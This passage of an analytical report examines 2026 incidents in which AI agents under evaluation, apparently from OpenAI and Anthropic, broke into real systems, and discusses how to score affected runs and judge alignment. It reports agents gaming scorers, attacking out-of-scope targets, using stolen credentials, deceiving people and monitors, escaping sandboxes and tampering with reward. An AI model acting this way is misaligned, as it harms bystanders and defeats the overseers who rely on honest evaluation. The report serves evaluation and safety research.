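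None of the four sets of rules would have ensured that Australia heard sooner. Reports under the EU code go to Brussels, and reports under the state laws go to California and New York. The Cyber Resilience Act concerns flaws in products. A company could have met every deadline without telling the portal's owner. Australia's own data breach law doesn't solve this either, because it mainly requires the organisation holding personal information to report a breach, which it can't do if it hasn't noticed the breach.

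The Medicare case strengthens the argument for a duty to tell the victim, however small the harm. If the effects really were minor, a company weighing severity would have given the notice low priority, yet the government plainly thought it should have been told.

Such a duty would still start only when the lab discovered the breach, and Anthropic took months to discover its January incident. A legal deadline has to be combined with monitoring, or it gives companies a reason not to look hard for breaches.

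Victims who notice an intrusion can report it to the authorities themselves, as Hugging Face did before it knew who was responsible. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent. Still, a police report about a criminal intruder is a poor way for a government to learn that a lab's test has gone wrong.

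### Public databases and the missing register

Several public databases collect AI incidents, mostly from news coverage. The OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, runs one of the best known. Its entry on Anthropic's cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, classifies them by industry, who was harmed and type of harm. An AI system wrote the summary, which covers three organisations from April to July and so omits the fourth incident, from January. The OECD says the entry does not represent its official views.

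Such a database helps people count incidents and notice trends. It is much less useful to an evaluator who wants to know whether their own test has the same problem, because the entry lists the cause of the breaches only as "misconfigured test environments". The evaluator would need to know which supplier's environment was involved, which versions had the wrong setting, how to check for it and whether somebody has fixed it.

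There appears to be no shared register of flaws in evaluation infrastructure. The CVE system covers vulnerabilities in products, but a faulty scorer or an internet connection left open in one supplier's tests would not normally get a CVE number. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has an agreement for sharing information about vulnerabilities and threats, but only among its members. Benchmark developers, government institutes and smaller testing firms need the same information.

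Irregular's tests are the strongest argument for a register. Models from at least two of its customers appear to have attacked the same real business, and each customer had to find out separately or wait to be told. If a register had listed the test and the kind of flaw, every customer could have learned on the same day which transcripts to read first.

Models would read a fully public register, as OpenAI's agents read the ExploitGym paper, either during training or while searching for help with a task. Ordinary vulnerability databases don't carry this risk to the same degree. A sensible compromise, borrowed from coordinated disclosure, would be to send entries about unrepaired flaws only to the people who run the affected tests, then publish a short version naming the test, the affected versions and the kind of flaw once the flaw is repaired. Evaluators could then withdraw or correct old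 scores, and a model that found the public entry would learn only about a flaw that no longer worked.

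## What the discovery shows about capability, and what happens to the score

An evaluator who learns that a model used a flaw has to ask whether the score still measures what the test was built to measure and, separately, whether using the flaw took skill. The answers often differ. A model that copies a solution from a configuration file gets an invalid score and shows almost no ability. OpenAI's agents also departed from the ExploitGym task, but in doing so they found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a commercial product. That is arguably harder than the benchmark itself, which gives the model the vulnerability at the start.

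### What an ExploitGym score measures

An ExploitGym score measures skill at turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs from 161 software projects, 185 involve V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 involve the Linux kernel. Testers can switch standard defences on or off for each task, and the main results come from runs with them off. When Wang and colleagues repeated each model's solved tasks with the defences on, Claude Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120. Even a valid score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions.

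A captured flag is evidence that a model carried out an attack, but the model may not have used the assigned vulnerability. The benchmark's AI judge checks whether it did. Some models capture many more flags overall than they do through the intended solution.

| Model | Flags captured | Solved as intended | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
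| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |

In most of the other cases, the model came across a more useful bug near the assigned one and switched to it. More rarely, it decided the assigned vulnerability was unusable and searched the program for another. Wang and colleagues regard this as an important sign of capability in itself, and it is, though they also note that the other bug may have been easier to exploit or already known to the model. They use the stricter count because it compares models on the same problem. The choice affects the size of the gap between models, since Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 16 flags but by 37 intended solutions.

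The stricter count depends on the judge. On 58 transcripts that human experts had labelled, a judge running on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, and one running on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 56 times. Both times the second judge was wrong, it gave a model credit for an unrelated bug. These are good results, but they are weak evidence of how the judges would handle a transcript that an agent had doctored to mislead them.

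### What OpenAI's scorer did not check

OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such judge, so its scorer would have accepted the flags that agents had learned to derive. Wijk and colleagues report that one agent had captured its real flag and confirmed that the derived one matched. A score earned with derived flags is no evidence of hacking skill, because the agent doesn't have to attack its target to get them.

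In principle, every agent on the message board could have passed its task this way, even if the task was impossible. The published evidence doesn't show how many did. The agents' mistaken belief in a stricter judge may have protected the results. Wijk and colleagues did not look closely at what the agents finally submitted, and early on July 12 many of the most active agents stopped abruptly, probably before submitting anything. To correct the scores, OpenAI would have to check the runs one by one.

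The number of solvable tasks is also uncertain. OpenAI says no model has ever correctly answered 198 of the tasks, which is 22 per cent of the total. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, are impossible to exploit through the assigned vulnerability. If both figures are right, models have given correct answers to between about 70 and 160 tasks that have no intended solution. This could happen if an answer counted as correct whenever the flag matched. The estimate may also be too high. Either way, some of the other 700 tasks may not be solvable as intended. A score above 78 per cent, which would require solving some of the 198, is a good reason to read the transcripts.

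### Four ways to score the affected runs

Suppose a benchmark has *N* tasks, and a model solves *S* of them as intended and *F* through a flaw. The table uses invented figures of *N* = 898, *S* = 500 and *F* = 60.

| Treatment of the 60 | Formula | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | (*S* + *F*) / *N* | 62.4% | How often did the model satisfy the scorer by any route? |
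| Count as failures | *S* / *N* | 55.7% | How often did it solve the task as intended? |
| Exclude | *S* / (*N* − *F*) | 59.7% | How often did it succeed on the tasks where it did not pass through the flaw? |
| Report both | *S* / *N* and (*S* + *F*) / *N* | 55.7% and 62.4% | How much does the result depend on the treatment? |

Most readers want to know how the model would have scored without the flaw, and none of these numbers quite measures that. If *q* is the share of the 60 tasks that the model would have solved honestly, that score is (*S* + *qF*) / *N*. Counting the runs as successes sets *q* to 1, and counting them as failures sets it to 0, which is too low if the model took a shortcut on tasks it could have solved honestly.

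Excluding the runs gives the same result as setting *q* to *S* / (*N* − *F*), the model's success rate on everything else. In the example, that assumes the model would have solved about 36 of the 60. This estimate is probably too high when models use flaws mostly on tasks they can't otherwise solve, and the 198 unsolved tasks dominated the discussion on OpenAI's message board.

Exclusion also makes comparisons harder. If one model used a flaw on 60 tasks and another on none, their scores come from different sets of tasks, and the first model's set is probably missing some of the hardest tasks for that model. An evaluator who excludes a task should drop it for every model. CAISI's *Background* points out that counting the runs as successes penalises models that keep to the intent of the instructions.

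All four results also depend on reviewers finding the affected runs. If 20 of the 500 apparently honest solutions used a flaw that reviewers missed, the true rate of intended solutions in the example is 53.5 per cent, lower than any figure in the table.

For most purposes, it is best to lead with the rate that counts the affected runs as failures and print the raw rate and the number of affected runs beside it. Readers can then calculate the rate with those runs excluded. A task that is impossible for everyone should be removed from the total for all models, because failing it gives no information about any of them. But it should be removed only after someone has shown that it is impossible, because dropping every task that no model has solved would also remove the hardest valid ones.

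### What evaluators do now

METR normally counts cheating as failure, and its definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task disallows. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent harness. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

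METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on the scoring rule.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

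The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a far bigger spread than in the invented example. Discarding the runs gave an especially uncertain result because it left no data for several long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It instead used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That approach is sensible, but it meant that an independent evaluation relied partly on the developer's own figures.

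The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of its published results include a success achieved through undetected cheating. To study how often models try to cheat, it also ran an AI monitor over its cyber evaluations of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All five tried to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases.

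AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. CAISI cites a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic that did find a relationship, using versions of common benchmarks that can't be solved honestly. The results may differ because the studies used different tests. Evaluators therefore can't adjust scores with a standard discount for cheating and have to review each model's transcripts.

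At the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman counted only successful cheating. They divided it into solution contamination, where the model finds the answer, and grader gaming, where it satisfies the scorer without doing the task. On SWE-bench Verified, 0.1 per cent of logs showed contamination and 0.2 per cent showed grader gaming. The highest rate they found was 4.8 per cent, on the benchmark where models crashed servers. CAISI had people check every successful case, but warns that the benchmarks' logs may come from different models and numbers of attempts.

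AISI's 14.1 per cent attempt rate is consistent with CAISI's success rates of fractions of a per cent, because most attempts fail. The success rate determines how far the score is wrong, though a high attempt rate still means more transcripts to review. Even a low average success rate can hide a large effect on one benchmark. CAISI's background page reports that when the testing company Scale AI blocked its models' access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks they were working on, performance fell by about 15 per cent. Closing the route and testing again measures the effect more directly than estimating it from transcripts.

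CAISI judges whether a score is valid by the evaluator's intent, not the model's. If a model succeeds by a forbidden method, the score is equally invalid whether the model misread the rules or knowingly broke them. Evaluators can therefore correct the score without first settling what the model understood. CAISI also recommends closing loopholes, stating the rules in the prompt and agreeing for each benchmark on which tools agents may use. Without such agreement, one institution may treat a web search as cheating while another allows it.

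### What makes an exploit strong evidence of skill

A successful exploit proves that the model could carry out that attack at least once in that particular set-up. How much more it shows depends mainly on what the model had to find out for itself. Discovering an unknown vulnerability and building an attack on it is strong evidence of skill, because the model can't have looked up the answer. Adapting a published attack is weaker evidence, but it still takes some skill. Guessing a weak password shows very little, since automated tools have done that for decades. Using a credential that somebody left in public shows only that the model can search.

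Training can make these categories hard to tell apart. The main model in the Hugging Face attack may have been building on habits it learned while the first message board was open, so its later discoveries in the repository are weaker evidence of invention than they would be from a model that had never seen the board.

The number of agents also affects what a success shows about capability. One success in 20,000 independent attempts suggests a success rate of about 1 in 20,000 per attempt, which is alarming for containment but far too low for the model to succeed whenever it is asked. Agents that share results aren't independent, and an agent that repeats an exploit from another's instructions has shown only that it can follow them. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents on the board reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even in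 a very long run. Some agents sacrificed their own runs to learn how the scorer behaved after a submission, and a lone agent couldn't have used that information because its run would have ended.

The investigators also say that, without more experiments, they can't tell how difficult some of these milestones were or how much of the coordination was a distraction. The agents never found a general way to fool the judge they imagined. The incident is therefore good evidence of what a large group of agents can do together, but much less clear evidence of what any one of them can do alone. An attacker who can afford the computing power could also use a group, so evaluators should report both group and individual capabilities.

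Compute affects the result even for a single agent. Given six hours per ExploitGym task, Mythos Preview was still solving new ones well after the usual two-hour limit, while Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after about 30 minutes. OpenAI gave some of its agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products offer, and many ran for days. An exploit that took three days is evidence of capability, but a report should give the budget, because an ordinary user may not be able to pay for the same attempt.

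Switching off safeguards doesn't weaken the evidence about the model, but it limits what we can conclude about the product. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default safety filters back on, the filters blocked GPT-5.5 in 88.2 per cent of cases before it took any action, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. Safety training can also hide ability. Even without the filters, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks, and those refusals count as failures although the model might have been able to solve them.

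### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents

The steps in an incident usually vary widely in difficulty, so it makes more sense to assess each one separately than to rate the attack as a whole.

| Step | What it required | Evidence of hacking skill |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: message board on the repository | Ordinary permissions | Weak, though inventive |
| OpenAI: administrator access on June 26 | An unknown vulnerability in a commercial product | Strong |
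| OpenAI: use of Hugging Face accounts | Credentials exposed in a public dataset | Weak |
| OpenAI: commands on Hugging Face's servers | Vulnerabilities that the agents found, with hundreds sharing results | Strong for the group, less clear for one agent |
| OpenAI: spread through Hugging Face | Stolen credentials and an account with excessive rights | Moderate |
| OpenAI: control of its own host on July 19 | A published vulnerability and existing attack code, which agents adapted | Moderate |
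| Anthropic: Opus 4.7 enters a real company | Basic weaknesses in the company's site | Weak |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 publishes a package | Hours of setting up accounts; a credential leaked by a scanner | Weak for hacking, stronger for sustained work |

OpenAI's incident is still much stronger evidence of hacking ability than Anthropic's. Willison (2026) took the same view, calling Anthropic's cases similar but "less impressive". OpenAI says its agents attacked "hardened production environments", which is only partly fair because the excessive rights at Hugging Face made the later stages of the attack easier.

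The Opus 4.7 run that failed on its fictional target deserves a zero. Its break-in at a real company does little to change that assessment, since Irregular says most leading models could have done the same. The Mythos 5 case reveals more about the model's ability to keep working through practical obstacles. A real attacker would need that ability, but a capture-the-flag score doesn't measure it separately.

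The models in the first three incidents at Anthropic still had their safety training, so their break-ins are a lower bound on what they could do. Versions without that training might have gone further.

### The missing control group

A sceptic could object that an unplanned event is only an anecdote, since nobody stated a hypothesis beforehand or ran a comparison, and the event became public because it was dramatic. AISI has made a related criticism of planned tests for scheming, which look for signs that a model is secretly working against its developers. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, an AISI report found that many relied on anecdotal evidence and lacked hypotheses and control conditions.

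The objection is weaker against a claim about ability, because one verified break-in proves that a break-in was possible under those conditions. It applies fully to claims about how often the model would succeed, whether it is better than earlier models, or whether the message board made the difference, because a single incident can't settle any of those.

A planned rerun can. The evaluator builds a sealed copy of the environment, with the vulnerability still in place and no path to anyone else's systems, and decides in advance what will count as success. Then they change one condition at a time:

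- An older model in the same environment shows whether the exploit marks a new level of ability.
- A single agent with the same total budget as a group shows how much sharing contributed.
- A repaired copy shows whether the model succeeds by some other route, and provides an honest score for the affected tasks.

The last comparison also gives the missing *q* in the scoring formula. If the invented model solved 12 of its 60 affected tasks once the flaw was closed, its corrected score would be 512 out of 898, or 57.0 per cent. This is more informative than choosing between 55.7 per cent, which counts all 60 tasks as failed, and 62.4 per cent, which counts them all as solved.

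OpenAI ran a rerun of this kind after the breach, comparing its research prompts with its commercial coding set-up. But OpenAI measured how often models attacked out-of-scope systems, so the results can't show whether a lone agent could have found the same vulnerabilities.

Rare events are expensive to measure by rerunning an evaluation because they take so many runs. If a model never succeeds in *n* independent runs, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that its success rate is below about 3 / *n*. At that confidence, ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 runs without a success, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. By Wang and colleagues' estimates, a single pass of GPT-5.5 through all 898 ExploitGym tasks costs about $31,000. A cheaper method is to restart from a point in the original transcript just before the exploit and see how often the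 model takes the next step. This measures how difficult the step is, but not how often a model would get that far.

These comparisons also require access to the model. Locking away the main model in the Hugging Face attack was reasonable as containment, but it prevents anyone from running the comparisons on that model. GPT-5.6 Sol is still in use, and one of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server by reproducing another agent's exploit. An evaluator could test whether GPT-5.6 Sol finds that exploit without help.

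## What the discovery shows about alignment

A break-in proves that a model was able to break in. Alignment evidence is about what the model is inclined to do, and whether it keeps to what its developers and users intend. If a badly built test misled the model about its target, the break-in is weak evidence of a bad inclination. It is much stronger evidence if the model wrote that the target was off limits and attacked it anyway. Five questions decide how much weight an episode deserves:

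- Had anyone told the model what was out of scope?
- Did it recognise that its action was out of scope?
- Did it carry on after learning that the target was real?
- Did it hide what it did, or report it?
- Does the behaviour recur when the setting changes?

Researchers can largely answer the first four questions from transcripts, but the last one requires experiments. Saying that a model "knew" something is shorthand. Researchers can read what the model wrote and check whether its actions change when the evidence changes, but they can't observe a belief directly.

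### What the models knew about scope

OpenAI's agents had the clearest instructions. Their prompt told them to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often described the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task, and found no agent that judged it an intended part of the task. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another accepted that the attack was out of scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

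This check covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it can't show how many of the roughly 700 attackers understood what they were doing. But it is enough to rule out that all the agents mistook Hugging Face for part of the test.

A few agents showed restraint. One called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to do either, though it kept using stolen credentials. An agent also asked on the message board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and no email was sent. The agents could recognise a limit and keep to it, but they did not apply it to the break-in. They were using a hacked machine at the time, and the agent that objected to the email had itself found the credentials that started the attack.

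Anthropic's cases are harder to judge because its prompts set no limits on where the models could look. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), researchers cut off the recorded runs at various points and inserted questions. Opus 4.7 said in 89 per cent of its answers that its target was a real company, and in 75 per cent that it had authorisation to be there. It had assumed the company was taking part in the exercise. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not.

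Opus 4.7 could therefore work out the right answer about permission, but it raised the question in only 1.5 per cent of cases when Anthropic replayed key moments of the run. The early version of Opus 4.6 similarly treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise in 87 per cent of its reasoning passages, and considered that they might belong to a stranger in 1 per cent. This looks more like carelessness than defiance, though the effect on the company whose user data Opus 4.7 downloaded would have been much the same either way.

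### Why OpenAI's agents joined the attack

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 attackers gave in their reasoning. Most attackers gave several reasons. All 100 had joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
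| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the target | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 per cent by solutions or other runs. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, the agents broke into Hugging Face because it might hold something useful, not out of hostility towards it. Many had no clear idea how it would help. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers was looking for earlier agents' logs, and reasoned that even the logs of failures could contain new ideas.

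The wish to help other agents complicates the usual picture of reward hacking, in which a model pursues its own score. Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the rest, sometimes under pressure. One agent promised to sacrifice its run, then tried to delay by two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise, and it seems to have done so. But many of these agents believed the scorer would fail them anyway, so they may have thought they were giving up little.

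The cooperation probably came from training. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and it believes that this habit spread to improvised channels and that training then reinforced it. If so, the models were applying a useful skill in the wrong setting. This was still harmful, because an agent that treats other agents' requests as instructions can abandon its user's rules as soon as enough of the others do.

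### Did it matter that the target was real?

Anthropic used a method called resampling to test whether its models' stated reasons explained their actions. Researchers cut off the transcript of an incident shortly before a harmful action. They change one thing, such as the output of the last command, and have the model continue from there many times. Another model then checks how often the harmful action occurs. If the edit removes the model's stated reason for acting and the rate stays the same, that reason probably didn't drive the action.

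The method has two main weaknesses. Everything before the cut remains in the transcript, including earlier misconduct, so the model may be continuing a pattern. And when the researchers let the model continue for several turns, a second AI model has to invent the results of the first model's commands.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry PyPI, and wrote throughout that the internet it had reached was simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each command's output on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated about 1 per cent as signs of the real internet. The model could read the evidence correctly, but did not do so during the task.

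The researchers then resampled from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. Clearer evidence that the target was a real system raised the share of continuations in which the model said it might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which the model went ahead stayed near 45 per cent. This is the most damaging result in the assessment, because if the model had been acting on a belief that it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it go ahead less often.

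One edit did stop Mythos 5 from continuing by the original route. With an added line of output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never continued that way, though in 22 per cent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. So the model does respond to the fact that a target is real, but only when the evidence is unambiguous, and attackers' targets rarely provide such clear evidence.

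Reminders of scope had a similarly fragile effect. A message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays if it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40 per cent if three of the model's turns came in between. A rule stated once at the start of a run of nearly 1,900 actions may therefore lose its effect. However, the replays began after the misconduct had started, and a rule might be better at preventing misconduct than at stopping it.

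The other two models in Anthropic's main experiments responded to different things:

- **The research model** spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It reached that conclusion in 75 per cent of replays.
- **Opus 4.7** already accepted that its target was real, so a registration record showing an established business made no difference. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut its rate of touching the site from about 69 to 23 per cent, nearly all of it reading. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

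The research model's decision to stop attacking a real company looks less reassuring after resampling. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of cases. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, half of such runs would stop within about 120 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, some runs might never stop.

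These differences affect which repairs would work. Clear statements of authorisation would probably have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but they would have been less dependable with Mythos 5, which needed the reminder at the right moment.

### What the interpretability tools add

Anthropic also used interpretability tools to check Mythos 5's internal activity for signs of unstated doubt about what it wrote. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns a snapshot of that activity into a written description. Another measures how closely the activity resembles what normally comes before a particular word.

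Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of them (19 per cent), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. The second tool found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences about the simulation, compared with 8.2 per cent in a matched set. The autoencoder found stable signs of rationalisation in 4 per cent of the follow-up answers in which the model called its actions harmless.

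Anthropic calls this evidence weak, and that seems right. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and one such as "building a justification" may also be an accurate summary of a text that openly argues for something. The gap between 8.2 and 11.6 per cent is small, and the 19 per cent has no comparison figure. These results are consistent with the model doubting its own account, but the case that its reasoning was biased depends on the resampling.

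### Hiding and reporting

Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct. They found between three and six, or less than half of one per cent, and none of those agents tried to report it or looked for a way to. Some decided that reporting wasn't their job. Others saw no way to do it, and one noted that there was no user to notify. One agent that came across a private key in the logs did call for urgent containment, but it posted this to the message board.

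The agents' failure to report is hard to interpret because OpenAI had given them no obvious way to do so. It would be far worse if 700 agents had ignored a reporting channel. But agents that could break into a production server were resourceful enough to look for a human contact, yet almost none thought of it.

The agents tried to deceive machines much more often than people. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, and at least a fifth showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts to fool the scorer. The clearest attempts to mislead people were bland, false descriptions attached to malicious files and code changes. The agents wrote openly about their plans in their reasoning, which is some evidence that they did not have a settled aim of escaping human oversight.

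This finding depends on GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading. When it summarised a false description attached to a code change, it did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. A second AI review then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change. The investigators considered the original summary substantially misleading. There may be more deception in the transcripts than they found.

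Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its own four incidents, but Mythos 5 answered questions about them inconsistently. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13 per cent of ordinary follow-up answers and in 27 per cent when the researchers described the answer as a private note that no operator would read. When the model admitted a chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or reduced what it was doing in only 7 per cent.

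The same model behaved worse in the UK AI Security Institute's test, where it used fake identities against a software maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Perhaps the model behaved worse because a person stood in its way, whereas it had no maintainer to persuade while publishing its package on PyPI.

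### The effect of impossible tasks

By OpenAI's count, the 198 never-solved tasks made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the message board, and the other 700 only 7 per cent. Dividing each share by the number of tasks in its group gives the relative rate:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. Some of that difference is probably due to time, since an agent that solves its task submits the answer and leaves, while a stuck agent keeps looking around. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. Wijk and colleagues add that the task itself made this more likely, because an obvious next step for a stuck agent is to download another version of the target program, which leads it to the package repository.

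Not every agent with an impossible task joined the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the low end of "tens of thousands", and spread them evenly across the benchmark, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task. Even if all of the roughly 1,200 agents on the main board came from that group, they would make up only 27 per cent of it. This doesn't show that the others would have refused to join, because many of them may never have found the board.

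The Reward Hacking Benchmark gives a cleaner test of difficulty, because Thaman made the honest solution harder while leaving the available shortcuts unchanged. The harder versions had more data, decoys and tighter limits on time and memory. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models:

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
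| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The simple average across all 13 models doubled, from 4.6 to 9.2 per cent. Neither of the two Claude models' increases is large enough to be convincing on its own, but the overall pattern is convincing. It suggests that a clean record on easy tasks is poor evidence of how a model will behave when it gets stuck.

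Exploit rates also rose sharply when a chain of tasks reached its fifth step, the first one the agent could not check for itself. Where models showed their reasoning, they explicitly justified 72 per cent of exploits, usually by saying that the shortcut was efficient. The prompt did not forbid shortcuts, so these rates measure the models' readiness to take them, not their willingness to break a known rule. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and each run lasted at most 15 minutes, whereas OpenAI's agents had days.

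An impossible task is less dangerous if the model can leave it. When Anthropic's research model was offered a penalty-free exit soon after losing its target, it always took it. But later in the same run, while it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40 per cent of replays. An exit probably works best if the model knows about it before it becomes absorbed in a workaround.

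### Do other models do the same?

Anthropic built simulations based on the incidents and ran eight of its models through them, with an AI auditor simulating the environment. One simulation was a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. In that task, severe harm meant faking an identity, planting a malicious file, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Another simulation used ordinary programming and data work that a model could finish only by crossing its sandbox boundary.

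| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 does unusually badly in the first column. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, at about 30 per cent, are much better, as Anthropic emphasises, but they are no better than Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The figures therefore show a recovery from Mythos 5 rather than steady progress. The sandbox results look more like progress. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape, but its own chart puts Sonnet 4.6 higher.

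The absolute rates are probably too high, since the auditor was trying to provoke misconduct. A more serious problem is that in every harmful run of the capture-the-flag task, the model had said that something about the situation was fake. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. In these simulations, the models were right that something was fake. A model that attacks only what it believes to be simulated may be harmless if its beliefs are accurate, but the summer's incidents showed that such beliefs are often wrong.

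After its own incident, AISI examined this problem by replaying the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI's accompanying post (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

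This result is worse than Anthropic's, in which an unambiguous statement did stop Mythos 5 from publishing the package by its original route. Both results can be right, because the scenarios and the wording differed. Given both, it is unwise to rely on a single sentence in the prompt to protect bystanders.

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was a particularly bad case. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems sensible, because if this claim always excused the conduct, a model that too easily concluded it was in a simulation would pass every test.

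Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the models may behave worse when they think nobody is checking.

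Anthropic's simulations offer some support for the training explanation. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that their situation was simulated, and were less likely to take severe action even when they reached that conclusion. But saying "this is a test" is different from saying "these people aren't real", and a model could behave well because it thinks it is being tested while rejecting the idea that the people aren't real. The two sets of results therefore don't settle the disagreement.

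### What training contributed

OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from past training runs and found that cheating had increased over the runs that led to the Hugging Face incident. Probing of infrastructure also rose during part of one run. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed fairly flat, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. There was no control group, and models become more capable during training, so some of the increase could come from a greater ability to find ways to do these things.

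In an experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model on 80 real training environments that models had already exploited or reviewers had judged exploitable. It then tested the model in simulations based partly on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated internal and third-party systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring, and gave dangerous biological advice to satisfy a grader.

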